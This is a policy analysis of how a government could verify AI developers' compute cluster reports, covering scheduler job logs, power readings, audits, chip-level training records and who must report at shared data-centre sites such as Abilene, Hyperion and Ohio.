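Large clusters run scheduling software that assigns machines to jobs and logs each job. In the earlier example of a cluster capable of 2 × 10^20 operations per second, this log, unlike the capacity figure, could show whether the developer had spent 43 days of a six-month period on an undeclared run of 3 × 10^26 operations, provided that the log was complete and nobody had altered it.

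### A job record and a capacity report compared

| Field | Job-level record | Capacity report |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The team or customer that ran the job | Supplies the cluster's owner, but not the user |
| Chips used | Which machines, and how many | Sets an upper limit |
| Start and end | Date and time | Blank |
| Operations done | Chip-hours, or a count from the chips' own counters | Sets an upper limit for a given period |
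| Purpose | The owner's label, such as training or serving users | Blank |
| Model produced | The saved model, if the owner links it to the job | Blank |

A developer that owns a cluster is usually also its user, but not always. Cursor, for example, trained on Colossus 2, which a capacity report would have listed only as SpaceX's hardware.

Job records also take some work to interpret. Reflection AI's main training stage recovered from failure 103 times, and a scheduler might log each restart as a new job. In that case, an official looking for runs above 10^26 operations would have to add up the operations from all the jobs in each run.

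Outsiders should trust the purpose field least, because someone at the developer chose the label. Heim and colleagues think technical measurements could distinguish large-scale training from serving users without anyone seeing the code. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

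### What MIRI asked BIS to add

BIS's four topics for questions were all about models. In its comments on the proposed rule, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) asked for a fifth topic covering the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters.

MIRI wanted an inventory of the types and numbers of chips in each cluster, how they are connected, plans for expansion, and a list of any hardware the owner had sold or scrapped in the past six months, with the buyers' names. The inventory would avoid the problem of number formats, and the network details could lower the estimated upper limit on the size of a training run. If the developer in the example had 200,000 H100s but 120,000 of them were on a network suitable only for serving users, its largest ordinary run could use only 80,000. All this information comes from the owner, although its suppliers have sales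 records that could support it. Reporting it would reveal fairly little, because those suppliers already know most of it.

The questions about use were more intrusive. Owners would have to state what proportions of each cluster went to training and to running finished models, and estimate how much went to non-AI work. They would also report each cluster's total power use and any long-term electricity contracts. Cloud companies would identify large customers, including some below the reporting threshold, in case a customer was splitting its work to stay under it. A developer using its own cluster already knows what it is used for, but a cloud company, as MIRI recognised, would first have to find out what its customers were doing.

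MIRI also wanted operators to explain how they logged users' activity and how long they kept the logs, which is relevant to checking training claims. Its questions about security certificates, physical access to the machines and emergency shutdowns have little to do with such checks.

MIRI accepted quarterly notices but thought reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. It also wanted companies to tell BIS promptly, for example within a business week, if they unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold. This would make it less attractive to start a risky run just after filing a report. The rest of the submission asked for much more information about models, including new training techniques and companies' forecasts of future capabilities.

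Even with these questions, BIS could have missed the undeclared run. The developer could truthfully have answered that 60% of its cluster went to training, and nobody would have found that odd, because developers spend so much of their computing power on experiments. MIRI asked how long owners kept their logs but didn't ask for a list of jobs.

A list of large jobs would be more useful than percentages. Suppose BIS asked for every job above 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, a job of that size would take the whole example cluster about 35 hours, so the list for six months could contain at most about 125 jobs, and probably far fewer. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a developer could get round such a list by presenting one long training run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start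 from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce. That would be awkward for developers, who often have good reasons to continue training an existing model. BIS could instead ask them to name the model each job started from.

### Power readings

Only the owner vouches for the percentages and list of jobs it reports, but the electricity company's own meter gives power readings some outside support. A monthly total of electricity use would add little, since a cluster can use a great deal of electricity whether it is training a model or running one. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for detecting heavy computing, but says it can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation without other evidence. Ansari found no published study measuring how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

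Finer power readings might help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect the regular rhythm of training steps in a whole site's power draw, even if the rhythm drifts. The paper also estimates what it would cost an operator to hide it. But all its power readings come from a mathematical model of a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements, but only from one H200 chip, while a large cluster may have 200,000 chips in one building.

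Power readings would be most useful alongside declared dates. If the developer said that its only large run lasted 13 days, but the meter showed a steady pattern typical of training for 56 days, BIS could ask it to explain the difference. The readings still wouldn't identify the model. They would also be commercially sensitive, because anyone who obtained them could tell when a company's large runs started and finished.

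### Keeping the logs and auditing them

An owner could keep its scheduler's log on site and send BIS only a hash of it each day. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, but nobody can recover the contents from the string. If BIS later asked for the log, the owner would have to produce the version that matched the hash. This would stop the owner from rewriting the log after learning what BIS was looking for, but not from making false entries before sending the hash.

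An auditor could look for false entries by checking a random sample of the records. The undeclared run occupied the example cluster for 43 of about 182 days. If the developer had logged those days as serving chatbot users, an auditor who checked ten randomly chosen hours would have a 93% chance of picking at least one falsely logged hour. Smaller falsifications take many more checks to catch. Using the same method, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that an auditor would need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching an operator who has falsified one record in a thousand.

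Recognising a false entry is harder. To check the chatbot hours, the auditor could ask for records of users' requests and customers' bills. To check training, the auditor could rerun part of the job. *ReplayAudit* (2026) does this for companies that pay someone else to adjust a model for them. The trainer seals its records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. The test of this method used locally generated random numbers and didn't include proof that the training examples came from the agreed dataset.

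An auditor would also want the log to account for the cluster's full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that counting operations can mislead, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might declare 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Adding up chip-hours would be simpler. The log should cover all 4.8 million chip-hours the example cluster has each day, including idle time.

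Governments could send auditors now. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, but it takes a lot of labour and doesn't provide continuous monitoring. Auditors on site can also talk to staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that interviews and whistleblower programmes need no complex technology, but that it is unclear how well they work, because this depends on how many people are involved in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A six-week run on 200,000 chips would be difficult to hide from the engineers responsible for them.

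The auditor, rather than the owner, would vouch for the result, but the owner would have to let an outsider see job names, staffing and perhaps parts of its code. The auditor could report only whether the owner had declared its jobs accurately, so these details would stay on site.

### Shavit's scheme for records made by the chips

Shavit's scheme is for governments that don't trust the owner to keep an honest log. It works as follows:

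1. At random moments, the firmware on a chip (its built-in control software) briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and keeps it on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The owner can't swap in a harmless model beforehand, because it doesn't know when the pause will come.
3. For every run, the owner keeps a "training transcript" containing the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript.
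4. The inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of chip owners. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
5. On a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors rerun short stretches of the transcript to check that the training really led to the recorded copy. They can then check the run's total operations or its data against the rules, without seeing the raw data.

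Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips to catch a very large run. In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 H100s and the rule concerns runs above 1.27 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take about 4,030 chips a year at full speed, or 4% of the total. If each chip records its memory once every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will do so at least once in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and with 60 inspections a year the chance of catching the run is:

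1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%

That is only five chips a month. Copies made before a run passes the limit cannot show that it did, so the calculation applies to runs that continue to at least twice the limit. For a run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10^23 operations), the same owner would face about 24,300 inspections a year.

The fifth step is the least certain. Researchers have fooled an earlier method for checking training transcripts, and Shavit leaves the design of a secure one to future work. Firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other scientific computing, so the scheme would have to exempt some chips. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Each saved version of a model can also take terabytes of storage, and each pause may hold up the other chips in the run. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one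 of 20%.

Nobody appears to have built the whole scheme. In April 2026 Ansari still classed proof of training as plausible but lacking a working prototype. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the closest tested system. Its software takes a compact fingerprint of the model before and after each training update, adds the fingerprints to a signed chain of records and reruns a random sample of updates. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The largest took up to 19% longer to train, close to the overhead Shavit feared. Even Reflection AI's Beam is more than ten times the size of the largest model they tested.

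Liu and Sharma designed their system mainly to make published research more trustworthy. It relies on a disguised program that they assume the trainer can't alter, which is weaker protection than firmware backed by physical inspection. It certifies a run the trainer chose to record, so it can't rule out other runs.

Some cryptographic proofs would let an owner prove what it had computed without revealing its model. These would suit secretive developers, but *OVIG* (2026) still describes them as costly and hard to use for routine large-model training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes an attack on such proofs in which a company chooses the numbers in a large model so that running it takes no more work than running a much smaller one, and the proof still passes. An owner could use this attack to make the whole cluster appear busy serving users while most of its chips trained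 something else.

### Verifying which chips worked together

Another proposal would fill in fewer fields of the job record. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call it "verifiable cluster configuration". They are concerned that a developer could report only some of the chips in a training run. Each chip would therefore carry a cryptographic identity and check the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. Encrypting the traffic would keep out any chip without the right key, so an official could learn how many chips had been able to work together.

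The same mechanisms could limit the size of a cluster. In one version, the chips come in fixed groups, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to chips outside it. In the other, each chip can communicate with only a set number of others, and the owner needs a regulator's permission to raise that number. A reporting duty wouldn't need either limit.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest filling in the operations field with measurements that chips take of their own activity and sign with a secret key. An official could then check that the measurements came from those chips. The signatures would reveal little about the model, but they wouldn't show the purpose of the work.

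Parts of the technology exist. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, though encrypting the fast links between GPUs would probably take extra hardware. Operators have software that shows how their clusters are connected, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt it would resist a determined owner. A few compromised devices could also pass averaged updates between two supposedly separate clusters, much as distant sites do in low-communication training.

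The proposal came out of a workshop in August 2024, and no complete version seems to exist as of 2026. Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative and says secure counting of operations needs further research. Ansari cites an estimate that such chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough owners to have the new chips. Even if manufacturers began now, most clusters would lack these features into the 2030s.

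Network equipment might be quicker, because it can work with chips that owners already have. Cankaya and colleagues describe a device that would sit between a cluster and the outside world and hash everything that passed in or out. An auditor would receive only the hashes, and could later ask the owner to produce the matching data in a secure facility. For an own cluster, this could show whether the chips the owner logged as serving users had handled any requests.

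Cankaya and colleagues intend the device to make it impractical to get the results of secret training out unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop the training itself. They assume that someone is watching the site for other connections. They have published a specification and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The owner would also have to keep all the data behind the hashes for as long as the rules required. That data could include users' conversations with a chatbot, which would be a large sacrifice of privacy for a check on training.

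### Is reporting on use worth it?

A list of data centres' addresses and capacities is weak evidence of what developers are training. As Shavit points out, even if a government knows every relevant facility, training a useful model and training one for criminals look the same from outside and need the same hardware. The list is still useful because Shavit's scheme requires inspectors to know who owns which chips, and they can't visit a data centre that they don't know about.

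Companies have reason to worry about reporting more. Sastry and colleagues support oversight of computing power, but they list leaks of commercial and strategic information and threats to personal privacy among its risks. A rival that learned how an owner divided its cluster could estimate how much it cost the owner to serve customers, and a sudden shift towards training might be a sign of a new model. The trade associations had already told BIS that its proposed rule would take more work than BIS expected, and MIRI's questions would have added to that work.

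MIRI agreed that the information was extremely sensitive but didn't accept this as a reason for insufficient reporting. It proposed several levels of protection, with the highest for secret training methods and probably also for the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. Officials could share less sensitive material, such as test results, with selected agencies. MIRI didn't say which level should cover figures on a cluster's use, but the middle level seems about right.

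The companies' objection is strongest against the percentages, because rivals could learn something useful from them and BIS still couldn't use them to rule out an undeclared run. If owners instead reported a short list of large jobs and had to keep the logs behind it, most of the detail would stay with them unless BIS had a reason to ask for it. BIS would need people who could read a scheduler's log, which is a different skill from reading questionnaire answers.

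## Who reports when the building, the chips and the use belong to different parties?

An official who wants to see a cluster's logs has to know which company to ask. That is easy if one company owns the building and the chips and runs only its own jobs on them. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six companies share those roles. President Biden's order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster to report it, and several of the six could dispute whether that applied to them.

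### The layers of a data centre

Each part of a data centre can have a different owner. The land and building shell come first. Substations, generators, chillers and pipes supply the building with power and cooling. The chips arrive later in racks of servers, along with the network that joins them into a cluster.

A facilities team keeps the building's electricity, cooling and locks working, while a computing team maintains the machines, installs their software and decides which jobs they run. The two teams may work for different companies, and the model being trained may belong to a third.

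In colocation, a company puts its own machines in a data centre that someone else owns and runs. SpaceXAI has 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s in an Atlanta data centre owned by QTS, according to Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data. The chips' combined peak performance in 16-bit arithmetic is about a ninth of the cluster threshold, so SpaceXAI would not have had to report them.

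In a build-to-suit arrangement, a landlord builds a data centre to one tenant's specification and leases it to that tenant, usually for many years.

A company can also lease the chips from a lessor, which buys them and hands them over for a few years in return for regular payments. A cloud provider, by contrast, keeps running its machines and sells customers time on them. The lessor or landlord is sometimes a special-purpose company, which investors set up to own one set of assets and borrow against them, and it may have no staff of its own.

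### Owning, possessing and having access

The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines 33 terms, but not "acquire", "develop" or "possess". BIS's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) defined "company" and "training run", but not possession, ownership or operation.

In ordinary American law, the owner of a thing holds title to it and can sell it or borrow against it. A lessee possesses the thing for an agreed time and can generally keep others away from it, including the owner. Someone with access can use the thing while another person keeps control of it. For example, a car rental company owns its cars, a customer who rents one for a month possesses it, and a taxi passenger has only access to the taxi.

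The order's drafters seem to have distinguished owning from possessing, because they asked developers to report both the "ownership and possession" of model weights. Presumably a company could also possess a cluster it didn't own, so a developer with a five-year lease on 120,000 H100s in its own hall would have had to report them. A cloud customer arguably uses a cluster without possessing it.

That comparison is weaker when a customer has a whole site to itself for years. Nobody else can use the machines, and the customer may have chosen the chips and the network. A court could reasonably find that such a customer possesses the cluster, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. A colocation landlord is also a hard case, because the chips are in its locked building but it can't log in to them. Lawyers sometimes treat both the person who physically holds a thing and the person entitled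 to control it as possessing it.

The table applies the three verbs to each party on the most natural reading.

| Party | Acquires a cluster? | Develops one? | Possesses one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord that owns only the building | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Financing company that buys chips and leases them out | Yes | No | Not while the lease lasts |
| Company that leases chips and runs them | Arguably | Yes, if it assembles the cluster | Yes |
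| Cloud provider that owns its chips | Yes | Yes, if it assembles the cluster | Yes |
| Cloud customer | No | Arguably, if it designed the cluster | Probably not, unless it has the whole site |

"Develop" is confusing because property companies also develop data centres. BIS's draft defined a large-scale computing cluster as "a cluster of computing hardware" above the thresholds, so a company that constructed only the building and its cooling system would not have developed one. The order's phrase "set of machines" supports this reading.

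BIS's narrower trigger, "coming into possession", left out clusters that were already running, but it suits leases fairly well. Each time chips pass to a new lessee or back to the lessor, the recipient comes into possession of them and has something to report.

It matters a good deal that the reporting requirement covers lessees. Suppose three financing companies each buy 40,000 H100s and lease them to the same developer, which connects all 120,000. Each financing company has acquired only about 40% of the threshold capacity at 16-bit precision, so it has nothing to report, but the developer is running a cluster 19% above the threshold. If leasing the chips counted only as having access to them, nobody would have to report that cluster.

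### Abilene: one certain reporter and two possible ones

The first two buildings at Abilene stand on a site called the Lancium Clean Campus. Data Center Observer, an undated online directory, lists Lancium as the owner of the land and the electrical infrastructure. Crusoe designed and built the data centre and says it operates it. The company announced that it had formed a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to pay for the buildings (Crusoe, 2024). It later added six more buildings, which brought the cost to $15 billion and the planned power to 1.2 gigawatts (Crusoe, 2025).

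Oracle leases the site for 15 years and supplies the hardware, according to The Decoder. OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were working by 1 November 2026, with a combined peak of 2 × 10^21 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, 20 times the cluster threshold.

Oracle would have had to report this cluster under the order. It acquired the chips and put them in a building it leases, so it would struggle to claim that it neither acquired nor possessed them.

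Whether OpenAI would also have had to report the chips depends on a contract that outsiders haven't seen. The technology writer M.G. Siegler describes the chips as "sub-leased" to OpenAI. If that is literally true, OpenAI possesses them and would have had to report them. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) instead describes the site as part of Oracle's cloud, which would make OpenAI a customer with access. But in September 2026 the Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight buildings "have now been delivered to the customer", which sounds more like a landlord handing over premises than a cloud company selling computing by the hour.

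Crusoe has the weakest case for reporting, since it appears to own none of the chips. But it runs the buildings that house them, so a cautious lawyer might still advise it to report. Failing to report could have led to a year in prison, while an unnecessary report would have been little trouble for Crusoe.

If all three companies reported the full capacity, BIS would receive figures adding up to 6 × 10^21 for a site with a third of that. A shared location would not be enough to identify the duplicates, because Microsoft is due to have a separate cluster at the same complex. WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reported that Crusoe would build two more data centre buildings for Microsoft beside the first eight, after OpenAI decided against expanding there. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that Microsoft will have chips equivalent to 1.48 million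 H100s in them by the end of 2027. An official who kept only one report for the Crusoe complex could leave one of the country's largest clusters out of the count.

### Hyperion: many owners, one reporter

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has more complicated ownership but would be simpler to report. In October 2025 Meta confirmed a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the campus and Meta owns 20%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The venture is called Beignet, and Fortune (2025) reported that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of its bonds. The investment blogger findvalue23 writes in *Study* that Beignet will own another company, Laidley, which will own the finished data centre.

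According to its announcement, Meta will be the tenant of all the buildings for four years at first, with options to extend. The blogger counts five four-year periods from June 2029 and says they are unusually short to stop rating agencies from treating all 20 years of rent as debt. To reassure investors, Meta promised a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years of operation and the campus has lost too much value.

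None of this makes it harder to decide who should report. The venture's budget of about $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. Bloomberg doesn't list chips among these items, so Meta presumably buys them itself. Meta also manages construction and property for the venture, and will operate the site. It would possess the cluster under any reading of the word, while Beignet and Laidley would own buildings that house another party's machines.

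The arrangement shows that the building's owner is a poor guide to who controls a cluster. Advocacy groups worried about guarantees that protect electricity customers and asked Louisiana's utility regulator to examine the change of ownership, but the regulator declined, according to Business Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn’t warrant investigation*. A list of clusters by building owner would have recorded a new 80% owner at Hyperion, though Meta was still in charge of the project.

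Meta has since expanded the plan to 5 gigawatts of computing equipment and more than $50 billion, according to Biz New Orleans' *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Campus to $50B*. If Meta owned the additional buildings outright, the buildings on the campus would be split between two owners, but there would still be only one company to report the chips.

### OpenAI as a direct tenant

The landlord Vantage is developing another site for OpenAI near Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the site will hold chips equivalent to 3.6 million H100s. Oracle will own the chips, so it would again be the obvious company to report.

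OpenAI is itself the tenant in its newest lease, unlike at Abilene, where Oracle stands between OpenAI and the landlord. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported in August that OpenAI had signed a 20-year lease at a campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese company SoftBank, will own and operate the campus, and the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity should come online in 2028.

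It is less clear who will own the chips. Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own the hardware in Ohio and at a site in Milam County, Texas, based on announcements from 2025 that came before the lease. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said the site will let OpenAI "deploy" its "AI factories", which might mean OpenAI will run the machines itself.

If SoftBank buys the chips and leases them to OpenAI, SoftBank acquires a cluster and OpenAI possesses it, so both would report. If SoftBank sells OpenAI a cloud service, only SoftBank would report. If OpenAI buys the chips, only OpenAI would report, and there would be no cloud bills to compare with OpenAI's claims about training. An outside official can't yet tell which of these will happen.

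Nvidia has a large financial interest in the same site but possesses none of it. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes it, including up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than its value. This guarantee gives Nvidia no control over the machines while OpenAI is the tenant, so Nvidia would have nothing to report.

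| Layer | Abilene | Hyperion | Shackelford | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium | Joint venture of Blue Owl funds and Meta | Not clear | Not clear |
| Building | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital | The same joint venture | Vantage | SB Energy |
| Chips | Oracle | Meta, presumably | Oracle | SoftBank, on 2025 plans |
| Running the building | Crusoe | Meta | Vantage, presumably | SB Energy |
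| Running the machines | Oracle | Meta | Oracle, presumably | Not clear |
| Use | OpenAI | Meta | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who would report | Oracle, and arguably OpenAI and Crusoe | Meta | Oracle, and arguably OpenAI and Vantage | SoftBank, OpenAI or both |

### Buildings full of small tenants

Colocation can produce a cluster that nobody has to report. This is a worse problem than double counting, which BIS could resolve with a few phone calls.

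A landlord might have five tenants, each with 25,000 H100s. Together the tenants' machines can perform about 1.24 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, which is above the threshold. But each tenant has only a quarter of the threshold and the landlord has no machines, so nobody would have to report. That is reasonable if the tenants' machines are on separate networks, because they then form five separate clusters.

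But colocation landlords often run cables between their tenants' rooms to let them exchange data. If those cables were fast enough, all 125,000 chips would count as one cluster because of the word "transitively" in the definition. No tenant would possess that whole cluster, and each could truthfully tell BIS that it had only a quarter of the threshold capacity.

If the five tenants were small cloud providers and one developer rented all their chips, the developer could put them all on one job and reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days at 40% utilisation. Each provider would have records of a fifth of the run, and the developer would have access to the chips without owning them. BIS would have to add up the chips each user controls, as well as those each company owns, to catch this.

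Such a run would be awkward in practice. The developer would need five providers with compatible machines and spare capacity in the same building, and engineers at all five would notice that something large was going on. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could more easily rent a single cluster just below the threshold and train for longer.

### Foreign subsidiaries and foreign owners

BIS's draft applied only to a "covered U.S. person". The law firms Steptoe and Winston & Strawn (*Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, 2024) both noticed that the draft didn't mention subsidiaries, and Steptoe concluded that it probably didn't cover them.

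A subsidiary set up in Delaware, however, is an entity organised under American law, so it would have had to report in its own right. The gap concerns subsidiaries organised abroad, like the Norwegian one in the earlier example. If the parent's engineers ran the cluster, BIS could have argued that the parent possessed it, but little in the draft would have supported that argument.

A second gap concerns clusters inside the United States. In BIS's draft definition, location in the country counted only for individuals, although both law firms told their clients that the draft covered entities located there. A foreign company that owned a cluster in Texas in its own name would not have had to report it, unless BIS treated its American office as a separate entity.

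If SoftBank's Japanese parent company bought the chips for Ohio in its own name, it would have had no duty to report them under the draft, though an American subsidiary buying the same chips would have. Biden's order applied to companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" without mentioning nationality, so BIS's draft was narrower than the order.

BIS could easily close both gaps by changing the text to require a report on any qualifying cluster in the United States, whoever owns it, and on any cluster abroad that an American company controls through a subsidiary. It would have to define control carefully. Meta owns only 20% of the venture behind Hyperion but manages its construction and property and will occupy the whole campus. A test based on majority ownership would miss a foreign venture with the same structure.

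### What landlords know

Dividing a site among several companies also helps the government by making the landlord an outside witness. Crusoe's 2024 announcement about its first two Abilene buildings shows how much a landlord knows before any chips arrive. It gave the buildings' floor area (998,000 square feet), their power (206 megawatts), the tenant's expected move-in date (the first half of 2025) and the most GPUs they could run on a single network (100,000).

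That would almost have been enough to fill in a capacity report. The number of GPUs alone would not have shown whether the cluster was above the threshold, since 100,000 H100s fall 1% short of it in 16-bit arithmetic. The power figure is more helpful, because a threshold-sized cluster needs about 150 megawatts with H100s and less with newer chips. A tenant who filled 206 megawatts with AI chips would almost certainly have passed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings ended up with the equivalent of 255,000 H100s, about two and a half times the threshold.

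Crusoe published its figures 14 months before Epoch AI estimates the second building was fully working. If BIS had asked Crusoe, a developer would therefore have found it hard to hide the cluster or report half its real size. BIS would still have needed to confirm the dates, because Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025 but the first building was fully running only in late September.

A landlord can't see jobs, so its evidence supports the capacity figure and leaves the claim about training where it was.

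Landlords also vary in how independent they are of their tenants. Crusoe leased all of its first two buildings to one tenant, which its announcement identified only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale" company. A landlord in that position will not volunteer information that its tenant wants to keep private, so BIS would need a legal power to ask for it. At Hyperion, the owners depend on Meta to manage their property. Much of what they know about the site must come from Meta, so their confirmation would add less than Crusoe's.

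SB Energy should be a better source of information in Ohio because it will run the campus itself. If OpenAI ends up owning the chips there, it will have its own cluster and no cloud provider, but BIS could still ask SB Energy how much power OpenAI was using and when each building opened. BIS would not have a landlord to ask if a developer owned both the building and the chips.

### Who should have to report

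The simplest remedy would be to put the duty on whoever operates the cluster. BIS would get one report per cluster, from the company that has the logs. The wording would need care, because even people who know the sites well use "operates" in different ways. Crusoe says it operates the Abilene data centre. Tom's Hardware wrote that Oracle operates the facilities, while Epoch AI calls Oracle the owner of the chips "rather than the facility operator". They probably mean different jobs, with Crusoe running the building and Oracle the machines.

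BIS could define the operator as the company that administers the machines and decides who may use them. That would be Oracle at Abilene and Meta at Hyperion. For leased chips it would normally be the lessee, so a financing company with no staff wouldn't have to describe machines it doesn't run. In Ohio, SoftBank and OpenAI could work out from the contracts who the operator is. BIS would be relying on a single company for each cluster, so if the operator left one out, no other report would show that it was missing.

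Requiring a report from every layer would deal with that problem. The landlord would report the building and its power, the owner of the chips would report their number and type, and the operator would report the cluster's total capacity. BIS would need a way to match these reports. It could give each building a number when the landlord first filed and require the landlord to put that number in the lease. Oracle and Crusoe would then quote the same eight numbers at Abilene, and Microsoft would have its own two. Matching the numbers would let BIS count each cluster once. If a landlord reported a tenant with 200 megawatts and no operator had filed under that building's number, BIS could start its inquiries there.

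This would bring in many companies that don't think of themselves as part of the AI industry. Landlords also can't apply a threshold in operations per second when they don't know which chips their tenants use, so a threshold in megawatts would suit them better. A cluster of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 14 megawatts to reach 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so landlords could report any tenant with more than 10 megawatts of computing equipment. Some of those tenants would be banks or ordinary web companies, but BIS could rule them out with one question about their chips. If a tenant split its space among several affiliates, they would have to count as one tenant.

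Neither of these duties would reveal the developer that rents from five small providers. To find it, BIS would need to know about leases and end users. The order already set similar requirements for foreign customers. American cloud providers were to forbid foreign resellers from selling their services unless the resellers reported large training runs by foreign customers, and the providers would pass those reports to Commerce. The order also required resellers to verify the identity of any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". A domestic version could ask operators to name each customer that had used more than, say, a tenth of the threshold capacity during the quarter, and to report the most capacity that customer had used at once. BIS could then add up one developer's use across all its providers.

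Cloud companies would dislike this more than anything else on the list, because it would give the government a regular record of their largest customers. But the biggest contracts are often public already, as with those OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy have discussed, and a company that rents out tens of thousands of chips has to know who is paying. The record would be most sensitive for small developers whose plans aren't public, but most of them would be left out because they use less than a tenth of the threshold, or about 10,000 H100s.

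The best arrangement would probably combine a full report from the operator with a brief notice from the landlord giving the address, the tenant, the power and the date of handover. The landlord knows all four from the lease, and its notice would be the only part that didn't come from the companies whose claims BIS wanted to check. The operator's report could cover large customers in a few extra lines. Land owners, lenders and guarantors could be exempt. So could financing companies that lease out chips, unless a lessee stopped paying and they had to take back a large number of them, such as 100,000 GPUs.

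## How could a government tell whether cluster reports are complete and true?

An operator could leave a cluster out of its report to BIS, or list it with fewer or slower chips than it has. A landlord's notice would help catch this, but a landlord may depend on its tenant, and some developers own the building themselves. Others also have evidence about a large cluster, including the chip seller, the electricity supplier, the local officials who issued the permits and anyone who buys a satellite photograph of the site.

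### Chip makers' sales records

A chip maker records how many chips it sells and who pays for them, and its auditors check the totals. An official could use those records to compare a developer's purchases with the chips in its reported clusters.

The public has only rough estimates of chip production. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the number of H100s that Nvidia had produced by the end of 2024 at between 2.5 million and 4.5 million. The difference of two million chips would be enough for about 20 clusters at the order's reporting threshold, measured in 16-bit arithmetic.

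The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, commented on BIS's proposed rule in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It suggested requiring chip makers to report large sales and the identity of each buyer, and requiring owners of large clusters to report any chips they resell. It also proposed that BIS keep a registry of large clusters that lists each GPU. Later, BIS would check the registry more directly, for example with chips that could confirm their own location.

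Sales records don't show where the buyer installed the chips. Suppose Nvidia's records show that a developer bought 180,000 H100s, but the developer has reported only one cluster of 120,000. The other 60,000 may be in a warehouse or in a second cluster, which at 16-bit precision would be too small to report. BIS couldn't tell from the discrepancy whether the developer had broken the rule. If the threshold were around 1,000 H100s, the developer would have to account for almost all of the chips.

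The Future of Life Institute kept the order's threshold in its main proposal but suggested in a footnote that 10^19 operations per second might be better, because a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about a quarter of a year.

Sales records are least useful for checking reports from Google, which designs its own TPUs and uses many of them itself. The manufacturer would know how many TPUs it delivered, but no seller has a record of which Google data centre received them.

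### Electricity and permits

A utility knows how much power it has agreed to supply and how much its customer uses. In May 2025, Memphis's utility publicly reported that the Colossus 1 site was receiving 150 megawatts and that its operator had asked for another 150, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

According to Epoch AI, cooling and other equipment add 20–50% to the power that the computers need, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. A monthly bill would therefore understate the size of the cluster unless officials allowed for idle time.

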